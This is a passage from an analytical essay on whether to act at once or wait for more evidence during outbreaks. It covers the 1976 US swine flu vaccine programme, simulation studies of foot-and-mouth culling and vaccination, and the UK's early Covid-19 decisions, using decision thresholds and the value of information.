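Manufacturers grew the vaccine in hens' eggs and had just used their supply of eggs on the Victoria strain. Sencer therefore gave the government two weeks to decide. The vaccine did have to be ordered by then, but in his memorandum Sencer applied the same deadline to the decision to inject people.

| 1976 | Signs of swine flu | Chance of an epidemic | Vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|
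| February | Four cases at Fort Dix | Nobody gives a number | Kilbourne's laboratory begins work on a fast-growing strain |
| March | Thirteen cases, all at Fort Dix | Advisers privately think 2% to 20%; officials say "unknown" | Officials plan for 200 million doses, with deliveries from June |
| June | No further outbreak | Some advisers now doubt that one will come | Companies forecast 80 million doses by 1 October |
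| July | No further outbreak | Cooper again tells Ford "unknown" | About 100 million doses are waiting in bulk |
| October | No further outbreak | No new official estimate | Injections begin on 1 October |
| December | One case in Missouri with no clear link to pigs, and a few from pigs | No new official estimate | Officials suspend the programme |

Vaccine production was slower than planned. The manufacturers had hoped for two doses from each egg but got fewer, and one made several million doses against the wrong strain. Insurers then refused to cover the manufacturers, who refused to bottle the vaccine until Congress agreed in August that anyone with a claim should sue the federal government instead.

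The first injections came seven and a half months after CDC identified the virus. Even in September, the manufacturers did not expect to deliver 146 million doses before mid-January. Injections might have begun in the summer without the insurance dispute, but if the government had waited for a second outbreak before ordering vaccine, it would probably have had none that winter. The case for ordering in March was therefore strong, even if a pandemic was unlikely.

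### The price of a stockpile

Russell Alexander, a professor of public health on the advisory committee, asked in March what evidence would make the government store the vaccine instead of preparing to immunise everyone. A reporter who was present recalled that nobody answered. Alexander thought doctors should be cautious about putting foreign material into 200 million bodies, and in April he urged Sencer to hesitate to start injections unless there was another outbreak. By June, Albert Sabin, who had developed the live polio vaccine, was also arguing for a stockpile.

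A stockpile is an option in the economists' sense. The government pays for the vaccine now and gains the right, but not the obligation, to use it later. Sencer asked for $134 million, of which $100 million was for vaccine and the rest for operations, surveillance and research. A stockpile for everyone would therefore have cost at least $100 million, about three quarters of the budget for the full programme.

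Not injecting the vaccine would therefore have saved only a modest amount of money. The larger benefits would have been avoiding unknown side effects and freeing health workers' time. In December, a CDC official blamed the programme for a rise in measles because it had taken resources from other work.

Sencer's main objection was delay. CDC argued in June that a pandemic strain would become widespread in less than two months, while most vaccination campaigns would take two to three months. Each person would need another two weeks after vaccination to develop antibodies. Air travel made it unlikely that officials could confine the virus to one region while they vaccinated the next.

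Neustadt and Fineberg doubt some of the assumptions behind this timetable. CDC's staff assumed clinics would close on Sundays and have to recruit and train many of their workers during the emergency. One state health commissioner said his state could have vaccinated everyone it could reach in six weeks. Sabin wanted to train local volunteers in advance so they could vaccinate a whole area in one or two days. Vice-President Nelson Rockefeller suggested asking the Pentagon how to do the job in two to four weeks, but nobody followed up on this.

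Officials also had reasons that had little to do with the speed of the virus. A senior colleague warned Sencer how it would look if people died while the vaccine sat in a refrigerator. The White House saw no point in making the president decide twice. By June, state officials said their plans were too far along to change and would lose momentum if interrupted. That argument persuaded at least one committee member who had been impressed by Alexander's case.

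For a rough estimate of the effect of delay, suppose that an epidemic would kill 60,000 Americans, about as many as in 1957, and that infections would be spread evenly over eight weeks. Experts thought flu vaccines prevented 60% to 80% of cases. If this one prevented 70% of deaths, vaccinating everyone beforehand would save 42,000 lives. A campaign that began on the first day of the epidemic would save fewer, because many people would catch the virus before their injection took effect.

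In January 1977, officials estimated the risk of death from vaccination at one in two million. At that rate, vaccinating 200 million people would cause about 100 deaths if there were no epidemic. In the rule for two irreversible harms, K is these 100 deaths and H is the number of deaths that waiting would add in an epidemic. The government should vaccinate early if the probability of an epidemic is above K/(K + H).

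| Length of the late campaign | Share of people protected in time | Deaths added by waiting | Vaccinate early if the probability is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 weeks, CDC's slower estimate | 17% | 35,000 | 0.3% |
| 6 weeks, the state commissioner's estimate | 38% | 26,000 | 0.4% |
| 2 days, Sabin's hope, if every area could start at once | 73% | 11,000 | 0.9% |

All three thresholds are below the lowest estimate that most advisers held in March. On these figures, Sencer was right that a stockpile was a poor substitute for early vaccination, even with Sabin's volunteers. Real epidemics usually start slowly, which would leave more time for a late campaign, but officials might need weeks to notice the outbreak and respond.

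The calculation's weak point is its figure of 100 deaths, which nobody had in 1976. If the vaccine had been ten times as dangerous, or the epidemic a tenth as deadly, the thresholds would have been about 3% to 8%, within the advisers' range. The calculation also leaves out nonfatal illness, which would have included some 1,900 cases of paralysis from the vaccine and, in an epidemic, millions of cases of flu.

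### A summer without swine flu

The government did not yet have a vaccine, so it lost little by leaving the decision to vaccinate open until at least the summer. Meanwhile, it learned that the southern hemisphere had gone through its winter without an outbreak, and CDC traced rumours from Manila and Taiwan and found them false.

How much this should have changed anyone's mind depends on how easily the virus could have spread unnoticed. Suppose a virus capable of causing an epidemic that winter had only a 20% chance of going undetected from March to October. An adviser who had initially seen a 10% chance that this was such a virus should then have lowered it to about 2%, and one who had started at 2% should have lowered it to 0.4%. On the figures in the table, the first adviser should still have favoured early vaccination. The second faced a close decision and could reasonably have opposed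 it for fear of unknown side effects.

Most specialists felt that the odds of a pandemic were falling week by week. But when Ford asked on 19 July whether anything had changed since March, Cooper said no. A pandemic was still possible and its probability was still unknown. Neustadt and Fineberg point out that "there can be no fall-off from 'unknown'". Ford decided to continue. If Cooper had told Ford in March that the chance was perhaps 10%, he would have had to give a new number in July.

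Other governments planned smaller responses. Britain planned to vaccinate people at high risk and kept a small stockpile. Canada's national advisers recommended vaccinating about half the population, leaving out healthy children and most adults between 40 and 65.

### Forty million injections

The American programme had a false alarm of its own within two weeks. On 11 October three people over 70, all with heart conditions, died soon after being vaccinated at the same clinic in Pittsburgh. Nine states suspended vaccination. Laboratory tests found nothing wrong with the vaccine, and CDC explained that 10 to 12 in every 100,000 people aged 70 to 74 die each day. A coincidence like this was almost inevitable. CDC's staff had expected such deaths, but the agency had not prepared the states for them.

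The next warning came in November, when a Minnesota doctor reported that a patient had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome after vaccination. The syndrome is a paralysis that usually starts in the legs and moves upwards, and is occasionally fatal. About 5,000 Americans a year developed it anyway, so a few cases among the vaccinated did not prove that the vaccine was the cause. By 14 December CDC knew of 54 cases in ten states, and 30 of them were in people who had received the vaccine in the month before they fell ill.

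A CDC official told Congress on 17 December that the syndrome was about four times as common as normal among vaccinated people. *Responding to Vaccine Safety Signals during Pandemic Influenza* gives a preliminary figure of about seven times, and by January the estimate had reached eleven times. The risk to any one person was still small, about one in 105,000, which implies roughly 380 cases and 20 deaths among 40 million people. *Vaccine Hesitancy* also gives about one additional case per 100,000 people for 1976, but reports that findings from later research ranged from no proven link to one additional case per million.

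The field trials had only about a 3% chance of producing even one such case, because they included 3,000 volunteers and the risk was one in 105,000. The government could learn how dangerous the vaccine was only by giving it to many people, so stockpiling it would have kept the risk away from the public but left the uncertainty in place. Vaccinating high-risk groups first would have provided some of that knowledge while exposing fewer people.

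On 16 December Sencer's advisers recommended a suspension of one month, and Ford agreed. Nobody could yet state the risk on the consent form, so they could not ask people to accept it. Because there was almost no swine flu, the pause seemed likely to do little harm. But the manufacturers had combined all the civilian vaccine against the Victoria strain with swine flu vaccine, so the suspension also stopped civilian vaccination against ordinary flu. When Victoria flu broke out in a Miami nursing home weeks later, the new health secretary, Joseph Califano, released the combined vaccine for people at high risk, but the mass programme never restarted.

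### Whether the decision was wrong

The fact that no epidemic came is weak evidence against the decision of March 1976. If the chance of an epidemic was 10%, a government that prepared for such threats would see its preparations turn out to be unnecessary nine times out of ten. An epidemic would not have proved the officials right either, because Mathews's reasoning would have led to the same decision at almost any probability above zero.

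Lipsitch, Riley and colleagues (2009), in *Managing and Reducing Uncertainty in an Emerging Influenza Pandemic*, write that the choice early in an epidemic is usually between an intervention's small but nearly certain harm and a much less certain threat. Sencer, who ran CDC, and Millar, who managed its part of the campaign, use the same comparison in their defence. They argue that if the virus had been spreading, the benefits of vaccination would have far outweighed the risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome. Kilbourne, in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*, still defends vaccinating immediately rather than stockpiling as the best use of the little science available.

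Neustadt and Fineberg accept that the government could start making vaccine at the first hint of a killer virus, but they consider it a mistake to inject people without more evidence than anyone had in 1976. Alexander had made the same case in March and April of that year, so their verdict does not depend on hindsight, though hindsight may have strengthened it.

The two sides are partly judging different decisions. Ordering the vaccine in March was reasonable, since a later order would have come too late. Promising in March to inject everyone was premature, because the government could have delayed that decision for months with little harm. Starting the injections in October was defensible for anyone who still put the chance of an epidemic at 2%, but nobody in authority made that estimate or treated October as a time to decide. The programme went ahead because Ford had announced it in the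 spring.

The calculation also omits the effect on public trust. Neustadt and Fineberg expected CDC to be less persuasive the next time it raised an alarm, and *Responding to Vaccine Safety Signals during Pandemic Influenza* reports a lasting loss of public confidence. A false alarm can therefore make it harder for officials to persuade people to get vaccinated in a later emergency.

### Review points

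In 1977 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, recommended that health officials who have to act on very limited data set points at which to formally re-evaluate the programme. Sencer replied that they had done so in June, July and December. The critics' charge is still fair, because nobody had written down in March what the plan assumed or which findings would change it, so the first two reviews had nothing definite to test.

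Several of those assumptions had failed by the end of July. Children needed two doses, and there was not enough vaccine for that. The eggs yielded less vaccine than planned, and the insurers had withdrawn. Officials responded to each failure by repairing the programme, without asking whether they would still have chosen it. *Pandemic Influenza Planning, United States, 1978–2008* explains that before 1976, officials mostly began planning for a pandemic after somebody had detected a new virus, so there was no existing list of conditions they could use.

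Neustadt and Fineberg think officials should have answered Alexander's question before they started, by deciding what evidence would make them change course and what they would do instead. They suggest Sencer could have made the starting date depend on a trigger everyone understood, such as a second outbreak of a given size, which would have let him prepare the states fully without committing them to vaccinate. They also think a visible outbreak would have made everyone work faster. Congress, for example, passed the liability law within two weeks after a mysterious illness killed people at a veterans' convention in Pennsylvania, although the illness was not swine flu.

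Officials who use a trigger of this kind deliberately give up some of their ability to limit harm. Laboratories could not measure how deadly a new flu virus would be, so officials would have had to wait for evidence from human cases. Neustadt and Fineberg accept that some people, somewhere in the world, would have to die before the trigger was met.

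## Livestock disease: three studies of whether to wait

In 1976 American health officials never assigned a probability to an epidemic or wrote down what evidence would change their plan. Researchers who study livestock disease can do both in simulation. They assign each animal a price, run thousands of outbreaks and calculate how much a government would save by knowing more or by acting sooner. Three of these studies seem to conflict. In one, a month of learning saves £20 million. In another, the best day to vaccinate is day 40. In the third, taking even one day to decide makes the largest outbreaks larger.

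Two of the three studies concern foot-and-mouth disease, a highly contagious viral infection of cattle, sheep and pigs. In 2001 it reached 2,026 farms in Great Britain. The government slaughtered about 7 million animals, and the epidemic cost around £8 billion. Scientists and politicians argued throughout about how many healthy animals to kill as a precaution, because they disagreed about how far the virus travelled between farms.

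Culling is an irreversible form of containment. Officials kill the animals on infected farms in any case, so they must decide whether to also cull the herds on nearby farms, which may or may not catch the disease. Watching means leaving those herds alone while evidence comes in.

### Four culls and three models of spread

Shea, Tildesley and colleagues (2014), in *Adaptive Management and the Value of Information*, simulated outbreaks on a map of 188,496 British farms and compared four culling plans. The smallest culls only infected farms. The second adds "dangerous contacts", which are farms whose animals have met infected ones or that have been exposed in some other way. The third also adds contiguous farms, which share a border with an infected farm. The last culls infected farms, dangerous contacts and every farm within 3 km of an infected farm.

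The best plan depends on how quickly the risk of infection falls with distance, and the researchers used three models of this. In the first, the virus rarely gets beyond the neighbourhood. The second follows the pattern that investigators traced in 2001, with heavy local spread and some long jumps. In the third, the virus travels widely but infects few farms in any one place. An outbreak costs £1,000 for each cow and £100 for each sheep that dies of the disease or in a cull.

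| Plan (cost in £ million) | Local spread | Spread as in 2001 | Wide spread | Average with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infected farms only | 84.5 | 5,129.3 | 284.1 | 1,832.6 |
| Also dangerous contacts | 55.1 | 1,901.3 | 221.1 | 725.8 |
| Also contiguous farms | 81.7 | 1,162.2 | about 378 | 540.7 |
| Contacts and a 3 km ring | 259.8 | 2,537.7 | 381.7 | 1,059.7 |

The published table has 221.1 where this one has "about 378". That must be an error, because both averages that Shea and colleagues report for this plan require a figure of about 378. They also write that culling dangerous contacts is the cheapest plan under wide spread, but with 221.1 the two plans would tie. Repeating the calculation with 221.1 would give a value of information of about £9 million instead of £61 million.

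If Cᵢₖ is the cost of plan i under model k, and pₖ is the probability of that model, the expected value of perfect information is

minᵢ Σₖ pₖCᵢₖ − Σₖ pₖ minᵢ Cᵢₖ.

The first term is the average cost of the best single plan for somebody who doesn't know which model is true. If the models have equal weight, that plan is to cull contiguous farms, and it costs £540.7 million. The second term is the average cost for somebody who picks the best plan after learning which model is true, or (55.1 + 1,162.2 + 221.1)/3 = £479.5 million. Perfect information is worth the difference, £61.2 million, which is about 11% of the first term.

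All of this value comes from sparing healthy animals. If the virus spreads as it did in 2001, officials would cull contiguous farms even without the information, so having it saves nothing. The information saves £26.6 million if the spread is local and about £157 million if it is wide, because officials who had it would not cull those farms.

The larger cull is still the best single plan under the rule for two irreversible costs, (1 − p)K > pH. Let p be the probability that the virus spreads as in 2001. Culling the neighbours unnecessarily costs K = £92 million, the average of the two savings. Failing to cull them when necessary costs H = £739 million. A government that must choose once and for all should therefore cull contiguous farms if p is above about 11%. If the three models are weighted equally, p is 33%, so the government should choose the larger cull even though two of the models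 favour the smaller one.

### Learning after a month

Adaptive management lets a government start controlling an outbreak at once and learn from it along the way. Officials list the competing models in advance, work out what each predicts, choose a first measure, and change it as the evidence begins to favour one model. In the University of Nottingham's *Flexibility in disease outbreak management could save lives and money* (2014), one of the researchers explains that policy makers cannot put off all control until they know more.

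Shea and colleagues tested a version with one chance to change the plan, a month into the epidemic. They assumed that monitoring would have identified the true model by then and that the change would cost nothing. With the models weighted equally, the best policy is to start by culling infected farms and dangerous contacts, and to add contiguous farms later if necessary. This saves £20.1 million compared with the best single plan, or about a third of the value of perfect information.

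The cost of the month of watching can be worked out from the published figures. The smaller cull is the right plan under local and wide spread, so starting with it adds cost only in epidemics like that of 2001. The average cost of £520.6 million implies that such an epidemic would cost about £1,286 million. That is £123 million more than if officials culled the neighbours from the start, but £616 million less than if they never did. After a month, officials can therefore still avoid about five sixths of the avoidable loss, a leverage of 83%.

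Starting with the larger cull and relaxing it later works much less well. Shea and colleagues tried a second weighting, which gives the 2001 pattern a probability of 50% and each of the others 25%. Perfect information is then worth £45.9 million. The best policy starts with contiguous culling, and learning the truth after a month recovers only £0.78 million of that. By then the cull has evidently done nearly all of its unnecessary damage, and nobody can bring the herds back.

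If the government can revise its plan later, the probability of a 2001-style epidemic must therefore be higher to justify culling contiguous farms immediately. On the costs implied above, the threshold rises from 11% to about 42%. This agrees with Shea and colleagues' finding that adaptive management recovers less than 2% of the value of information once that probability passes 41%. Advisers who put the probability at a third should recommend the larger cull if the government can decide only once, and the smaller one if it will decide again in a month.

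A government that starts the larger cull late could lose more than Shea and colleagues estimate, because a month of monitoring might not identify the true model and a new cull takes time to organise. Even so, with equal weights on the models, starting with the smaller cull remains better until the loss from delay rises from £123 million to about £180 million. British officials did move from culling contacts to culling contiguous farms within about a month in 2001, though they had not planned to.

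The best plan also depends on the goal. The cost includes only livestock, but a country that exports meat may care more about ending the epidemic quickly so that trade can resume. The 3 km ring gives the best chance of ending it within a very short time, although it is not the cheapest plan under any of the three models.

Some of the benefit depends on planning to learn rather than just reacting to news. *Anticipating future learning affects current control decisions* (2020) compares passive adaptive management with an active form. Even in a very simple system, how officials used new data could change their first decision, and the active form gave them better information. But Doremus, in *Adaptive Management as an Information Problem*, complains that managers have tended to assume adaptive management is always best, and argues for using it only when it should improve results enough to cover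 its extra cost. The second weighting is an example, since £0.78 million would not pay for much monitoring in an epidemic that costs nearly £700 million.

### Vaccinating a thousand simulated farms

All of these plans act on infected farms immediately. Thompson, Gilligan and Cunniffe (2018), in *Control fast or control smart*, asked whether officials should sometimes do nothing at all for a while. Their model has 1,000 farms, one of them infected. An infected farm stays infectious for ten days on average and at first infects 1.5 others. Officials may vaccinate any number of healthy farms, but only once. The cost of the outbreak is

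farms lost to disease + 0.8 × farms vaccinated.

Officials don't know how fast the disease spreads, so they must estimate it from the outbreak so far. Thompson and colleagues simulated 100,000 outbreaks and compared the results of vaccinating on different days. For each day, they chose the number of farms to vaccinate based on what officials would know by then. The average cost was lowest when officials waited 40 days.

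Waiting helps officials in two ways. They can estimate the speed of spread better, and so vaccinate closer to the right number of farms, and the outbreak may die out before they spend anything. To separate these effects, Thompson and colleagues first considered only outbreaks that would last more than 50 days without control, and found that the best delay was 28 days. They then considered outbreaks of every length but gave officials the true speed of spread from the start, and the best delay was 30 days. Either benefit alone therefore justifies waiting about a month. However, officials can't apply the 28-day result in practice, because on day 28 they don't know whether the outbreak would last past day 50 without control.

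Outbreaks die out often in this model. The next event on an infected farm is a new infection with probability 0.6, or the end of its own infectious period with probability 0.4. If z is the chance that an outbreak starting from one farm dies out, then

z = 0.4 + 0.6z²,

because after a new infection two separate chains both have to end. The solution is z = 2/3. With five infected farms the chance falls to (2/3)⁵, or 13%, and with ten it is below 2%. Most of the benefit of waiting to see whether the outbreak ends by itself therefore comes while only a handful of farms are infected.

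The long delay also depends on the very high cost of vaccinating a farm, which is 0.8 times the cost of losing one. Vaccinating a third of the 1,000 farms would stop the disease from growing, because each infected farm would then infect only one other on average. Doing this on the first day would cost as much as losing about 267 farms. Never vaccinating would cost less, with an average loss of just under 200 farms. Two outbreaks in three would end after infecting about three farms, and the rest would infect about 583. Vaccinating every farm would cost more than a full epidemic.

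If vaccinating a farm cost a tenth as much as losing it, the same first-day campaign would cost only 33, and officials would have far less to gain by waiting. The 40-day figure is therefore best read as a result for a slowly spreading disease that is expensive to control. Thompson and colleagues present their model as a general illustration, not a description of any particular disease. They also note that withholding treatment raises ethical problems, especially when the patients are human.

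### The Control Smart Algorithm

A delay that is best on average will be wrong for most individual outbreaks. Thompson and colleagues therefore designed the Control Smart Algorithm, which reconsiders each week whether to vaccinate now or wait. It first uses the data so far to estimate how likely each plausible speed of spread is. It then draws one of these speeds at random and simulates the rest of the outbreak, with vaccination either now or on some later date. It repeats this many times and compares the average costs. If vaccinating now is cheaper than on any later date, officials should vaccinate. Otherwise, they wait a week and run the calculation again with the new data.

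The algorithm accounts for what officials will learn while they wait. When it simulates vaccinating in three weeks, it also generates three weeks of artificial data, re-estimates the speed of spread from them, and chooses the number of farms to vaccinate accordingly. The simulated result of waiting therefore includes the benefit of better targeting, which is the option value of waiting. In one example outbreak, the algorithm recommended waiting at the first four weekly decisions and vaccinating at the fifth, on day 29.

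Thompson and colleagues compared it with three threshold rules, which tell officials to vaccinate when

- the outbreak has lasted 15 days,
- eight farms have ever caught the disease, or
- seven farms have it now.

They had found in advance the best threshold for each rule and the best number of farms to vaccinate. They then simulated a million outbreaks for every strategy, varying the number of farms that each infected farm would infect between zero and five. The algorithm had the lowest average cost. It also led to fewer major outbreaks (those with more than 20 infected farms) and lowered their average cost. It still beat the other rules when officials began with a mistaken idea of how infectious the disease was, and when they could vaccinate only a few farms a day.

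The best fixed delay in this test was 15 days, much shorter than the earlier 40 days. One likely reason is that many of these outbreaks spread faster. Another is that the fixed rule sets the number of vaccinations in advance, so an official who follows it gains nothing from a better estimate.

Although the algorithm's average cost is low, Thompson and colleagues point out that when an outbreak is costly, the distribution of costs is "top heavy" compared with the threshold rules. A government that cares more about avoiding a disaster than about saving money might prefer one of these simpler rules. The researchers suggest that policy makers could also give the algorithm a different goal, such as minimizing the median cost or limiting the worst results.

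The algorithm also has better data than any real government, because the model records every infection on every farm as it happens. Vaccination in the model takes effect as soon as officials decide on it, except in the test with a daily limit. In a real outbreak, officials learn of infections late, and their response is delayed too.

### Stepwise control in American outbreaks

Smith, Webb and colleagues (2025) included these delays in *Potential benefits of adaptive control strategies are outweighed by costs*. They used a national model of foot-and-mouth disease in American cattle, in which the virus spreads between neighbouring farms and through shipments of animals. The first infected farm takes 15 days to report the disease, and later ones take eight. No vaccine is available for the first five days, and it takes another 11 days to protect a herd. Even if officials never hesitate, vaccination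 protects no herd for about a month.

Smith and colleagues compared two ways of carrying out the same measures. Under fixed control, the first report triggers a ban on moving animals within the state, culling on infected farms and vaccination of dangerous contacts. Under stepwise control, which they call adaptive, the movement ban and culling come first, and vaccination begins only after the number of new reports has risen by about 10% for three days. The official American plan is stepwise. They also tested both versions of four other combinations of culling and vaccination, making ten strategies in all. For each strategy they simulated 304,900 outbreaks, starting in every county of the contiguous United States.

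The choice between fixed and stepwise control made no difference in about 97.5% of simulated outbreaks. 89% of outbreaks never spread beyond the first farm, and the smallest 97.5% looked much the same even with no control at all. In the largest 2.5%, some of which reached more than 10,000 farms, stepwise control led to longer outbreaks with more infected farms in more counties. About 300 outbreaks (0.1%) were still going after a year under fixed control, compared with roughly 3,700 to 6,100 (1.2% to 2.0%) under stepwise control.

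Letting officials act sooner helped only a little. When they needed to see one day of rising reports instead of three, the largest outbreaks were smaller, but still larger than under fixed control. Requiring two days was no better than requiring three. If an outbreak lasted, fixed control had almost certainly introduced all its measures by day 50, whereas stepwise control took 150 to 300 days to reach the same point. Reports have to rise for several days in a row to trigger the next step, and a growing outbreak can easily have a day when they don't.

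### Which animals count

Whether the extra caution of fixed control is worthwhile depends on the costs assumed. Smith and colleagues assumed $255.50 for each animal culled, $6 for each animal vaccinated and $2.16 million for each day the outbreak lasted, mainly because of lost trade, so one extra day costs as much as culling about 8,450 cattle. They then counted the culls in three ways.

| Animals counted as culled | Cheaper version in the largest outbreaks |
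|---|---|
| Only those culled during the outbreak | Stepwise |
| All infected animals, including those that recovered | Fixed |
| All infected and all vaccinated animals | Fixed |

Foot-and-mouth disease rarely kills adult cattle. Under stepwise control, more animals catch the disease and recover, so fewer are culled during the outbreak. This is cheaper and kinder to the animals if the recovered ones are allowed to live, but the saving disappears if a country has to slaughter them afterwards to show its trading partners that it is free of the disease. The ranking therefore depends on an international trade rule as well as on how the virus behaves.

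The comparison also makes stepwise control look better than it should. Smith and colleagues left out any outbreak that was still running after a year, because they could not know its final cost. There were at least twelve times as many of these outbreaks under stepwise control. They also did not count the months a country must wait after an outbreak before it can export again. They therefore use the costs to compare the two versions, and warn against treating the costs as forecasts or the results as policy recommendations.

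In the other 97.5% of outbreaks the two versions cost the same. A standing order to vaccinate the dangerous contacts of infected farms affects very few animals when only one farm is infected. This weakens the usual argument for starting gently, which depends on the assumption that overreacting to a small outbreak is expensive.

### Why responses run late

Smith and colleagues had to assume their lags, but records from 2001 show how long real ones were. In *Causes of delayed outbreak responses and their impacts on epidemic spread* (2021), Tao, Probert and colleagues measured the time from each infected farm's report to the end of its cull, and then to the disposal of the carcasses, which may still spread the virus. Before the epidemic's peak in late March, culling took 2.67 days on average and disposal another 3.45. In early April the government set a target of culling infected farms within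 24 hours. The averages fell to 1.46 days for culling, still longer than the target, and 1.8 days for disposal. On one farm the cull took more than 40 days.

Culls took longer on large farms and when more farms were waiting. Every extra 100 animals lowered the daily chance of finishing a cull by about 3%, and every ten farms in the queue lowered it by 13%, so a queue of 50 farms cut the chance in half. Late culls let the virus reach more farms, which lengthens the queue and delays the next culls. Officials who wait for a week may therefore find that each later step takes longer as well.

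The early delays had a different cause. Before April, farms waited less when the queue was longer, the opposite of what a staff shortage would produce. Tao and colleagues think officials were slow to react while reports were few. If they are right, more vets and lorries would have done little to help in the first weeks, when delay does the most damage. Officials needed to decide early to treat a few reports as an emergency.

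Planners who ignore these lags will underestimate the epidemic. In simulations where officials met the 24-hour target from the first day, the number of animals and farms culled was only about 59% of the highest average in any scenario. Other delays come before the report or just after it. Laboratories need time to confirm the disease, remote farms are hard to reach, and owners may dispute their compensation. FarmingUK's *UK livestock disease defences under strain as outbreaks surge, MPs warned* (2026) reports that farmers waited three weeks in summer 2026 for test results for bluetongue, another livestock virus. Smith and colleagues left testing delays out of their model, so their lags may be too short.

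### Why the answers differ

Thompson's and Smith's groups agree that most outbreaks end by themselves. They disagree about how much officials gain by waiting to see whether one will, partly because reports arrive late. Early in an outbreak, infections grow exponentially. The next table combines Thompson and colleagues' ten-day infectious period with Smith and colleagues' eight-day reporting lag and three-day decision time.

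| Farms that each infected farm infects | Doubling time | Infections so far for each one reported | Growth during three days of deciding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 14 days | 1.5 | 1.2 times |
| 3 | 3.5 days | 5 | 1.8 times |
| 5 | 1.7 days | 25 | 3.3 times |

In the first row, officials who see late reports still have a fairly accurate view of the outbreak, and taking three more days to decide does little harm. In the second, an official who follows the rule to vaccinate at seven infected farms will actually start when about 35 are infected. By then the official has waited without choosing to, and has lost most of the period in which the outbreak might have died out. Smith and colleagues accept that stepwise control may still suit slower infections such as bovine tuberculosis.

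The researchers also score the results differently. Thompson and colleagues minimise the average cost, while Smith and colleagues look at the largest outbreaks separately. Reducing the average and avoiding the worst outcomes need not conflict as goals for a government deciding whether to wait, because large outbreaks can account for most of the average. Suppose that 2.5% of outbreaks infect 10,000 farms each and the rest infect two. The average is then about 252 farms, of which the large outbreaks contribute 250. Making the large outbreaks 10% bigger would raise the average by almost 10%, and even preventing all the small ones would not offset that. Large outbreaks have less influence on the average in the model by Thompson and colleagues because no outbreak there can infect more than 1,000 farms.

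Minimising the median number of infected farms would be a dangerous goal in a country like the United States. In most American counties, the median simulated outbreak infected a single farm under every strategy, including no control, so a government with that goal would see no reason to act.

The most important difference is what officials put off. In Thompson and colleagues' model, officials put off a campaign that may cover hundreds of healthy farms, so a false alarm is very expensive. In Smith and colleagues' model, they put off vaccination at $6 an animal, aimed at farms with a known link to an infected one. In the rule for two irreversible costs, K is large in the first case and close to zero in the second. When K is zero, the operator should contain at once, however unlikely the danger is.

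Shea and colleagues' findings fit both results. With equal weights, their best policy culls dangerous contacts from the first day and delays only the cull of neighboring farms. The American plan, by contrast, delays action on dangerous contacts. Smith and colleagues also found that measures aimed at dangerous contacts did better than those aimed at everything within a certain distance, whether officials introduced the measures immediately or in stages. So officials should act immediately on the few farms most likely to have the disease and wait before acting on the many that probably do not.

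Stepwise control might also do better with a better trigger. Smith and colleagues tested one based on a rise in reports. It does not compare models, estimate the speed of spread or consider the value of another day of data, so it is closer to the simple threshold rules than to the Control Smart Algorithm. They concede that repeatedly weighing costs and benefits might be cheaper, although it would probably require a less realistic model. Waiting would not have helped officials choose measures either, because the ranking of the best strategies was the same in both versions. Their results are strong evidence against pausing to confirm that a fast outbreak is growing, but weaker evidence against adaptive management in general.

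A real outbreak cannot easily show whether an aggressive response was justified. Thompson and colleagues mention the British outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease in 2007, which remained small after such a response. It might have remained small anyway, though some people took the outcome as proof that the response was justified.

### Learning before an outbreak

Officials can learn some of what they need without letting the disease spread. Bradbury, Probert and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying the Value of Perfect Information in Emergency Vaccination Campaigns*, simulated British outbreaks in which the government vaccinates all cattle within a certain distance of each infected farm. The researchers were unsure how well the vaccine works, how many days it takes to protect an animal, and how many animals vets can vaccinate in a day. They considered three possible values for each and treated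 the 27 combinations as equally likely.

The best single plan was to vaccinate within 7 km, at an average cost of £891 million. Knowing all three facts in advance would save £55 million. Bradbury and colleagues also calculated the saving from knowing each fact alone. Knowing the daily capacity would save about £53 million, or 96.6% of the total saving. Knowing how many days the vaccine takes to work would save nothing, because it would not change the choice of distance, and knowing how well it works would save little.

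The best ring size depends on vaccination capacity, because a large ring takes a long time to complete. If vets can vaccinate only 20,000 animals a day, the virus may escape before they finish, so a ring of 5 or 7 km is better. At 50,000 a day, they can manage 10 or 15 km. The government can find out which figure is closer by counting vets, vehicles and doses in an ordinary year. Testing the vaccine would take expensive livestock trials, which might not settle how well it works because its performance can vary with the strain and the brand.

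The written plan may still overstate what vets can do, particularly if infected farms are scattered across the country. But information gathered before an outbreak has a great advantage over what officials learn by watching one, because gathering it doesn't reduce their ability to control the disease.

Officials can also identify in advance the places where an outbreak is likely to become large. In the American simulations, the number of large farms, how closely farms cluster together and how many animals they ship affected the size of most outbreaks more than the details of stepwise control did. The worst outbreaks began in the Great Plains, central Florida and the dry region between the Rocky Mountains and the Sierra Nevada. Smith and colleagues suggest that officials could reserve stepwise control for outbreaks that start in safer counties. Officials could map those counties now, and would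 then need only the location of the first infected farm to decide whether to wait.

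## Covid-19 in the United Kingdom: the price of a week

In the livestock simulations, a few days of hesitation did little harm when an infection spread slowly and a great deal when it spread fast. Covid-19 was spreading fast in Britain in early 2020. The government ordered a national lockdown on 23 March, two weeks after Italy, and people still argue about how much harm the last week of waiting did. A lockdown is close to full containment because it keeps most people at home. Isolating the sick or limiting gatherings is partial containment, and watching means letting ordinary life go on while scientists study the virus.

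### January to March

*Module 2 Report* (2025), by Baroness Hallett, chair of the official UK Covid-19 Inquiry, finds that the warning signs were there once scientists realised that the virus had spread abroad and was making far more people seriously ill in China than official figures showed. Waiting could still bring better figures than China's, but meanwhile the UK's four governments could have expanded testing and contact tracing and planned for restrictions without confining anybody. They did too little of this, partly because they believed misleading assurances that the country was well prepared.

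Hallett calls February "a lost month". Ministers knew that in the reasonable worst case the virus would infect up to 80% of the population. Knock, Whittles and colleagues later estimated in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic* (2021) that it kills about 1% of those it infects, so the worst case meant roughly 450,000 deaths in England alone. It also became clear that the testing and tracing system could not cope with a pandemic. By then the virus had reached Italy, yet the prime minister did not chair COBRA, the government's emergency committee, until early March, according to the British Medical Association's magazine The Doctor.

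The first death in England came on 5 March. A week later the government asked people with a fever or a new cough to isolate themselves. Hugh Pym, the BBC's health editor, reports the Inquiry's finding that containment had failed by 12 March, but that scientific advisers did not recommend changing the policy because they didn't know how widely the virus was spreading. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, did not want the UK to be the first country to abandon containment, and preferred to wait until the World Health Organization accepted that there was a pandemic. The Inquiry thinks this was a mistake. Officials could have used more testing to find out how many people in Britain had the virus, which they could not learn from the WHO's declaration on 11 March.

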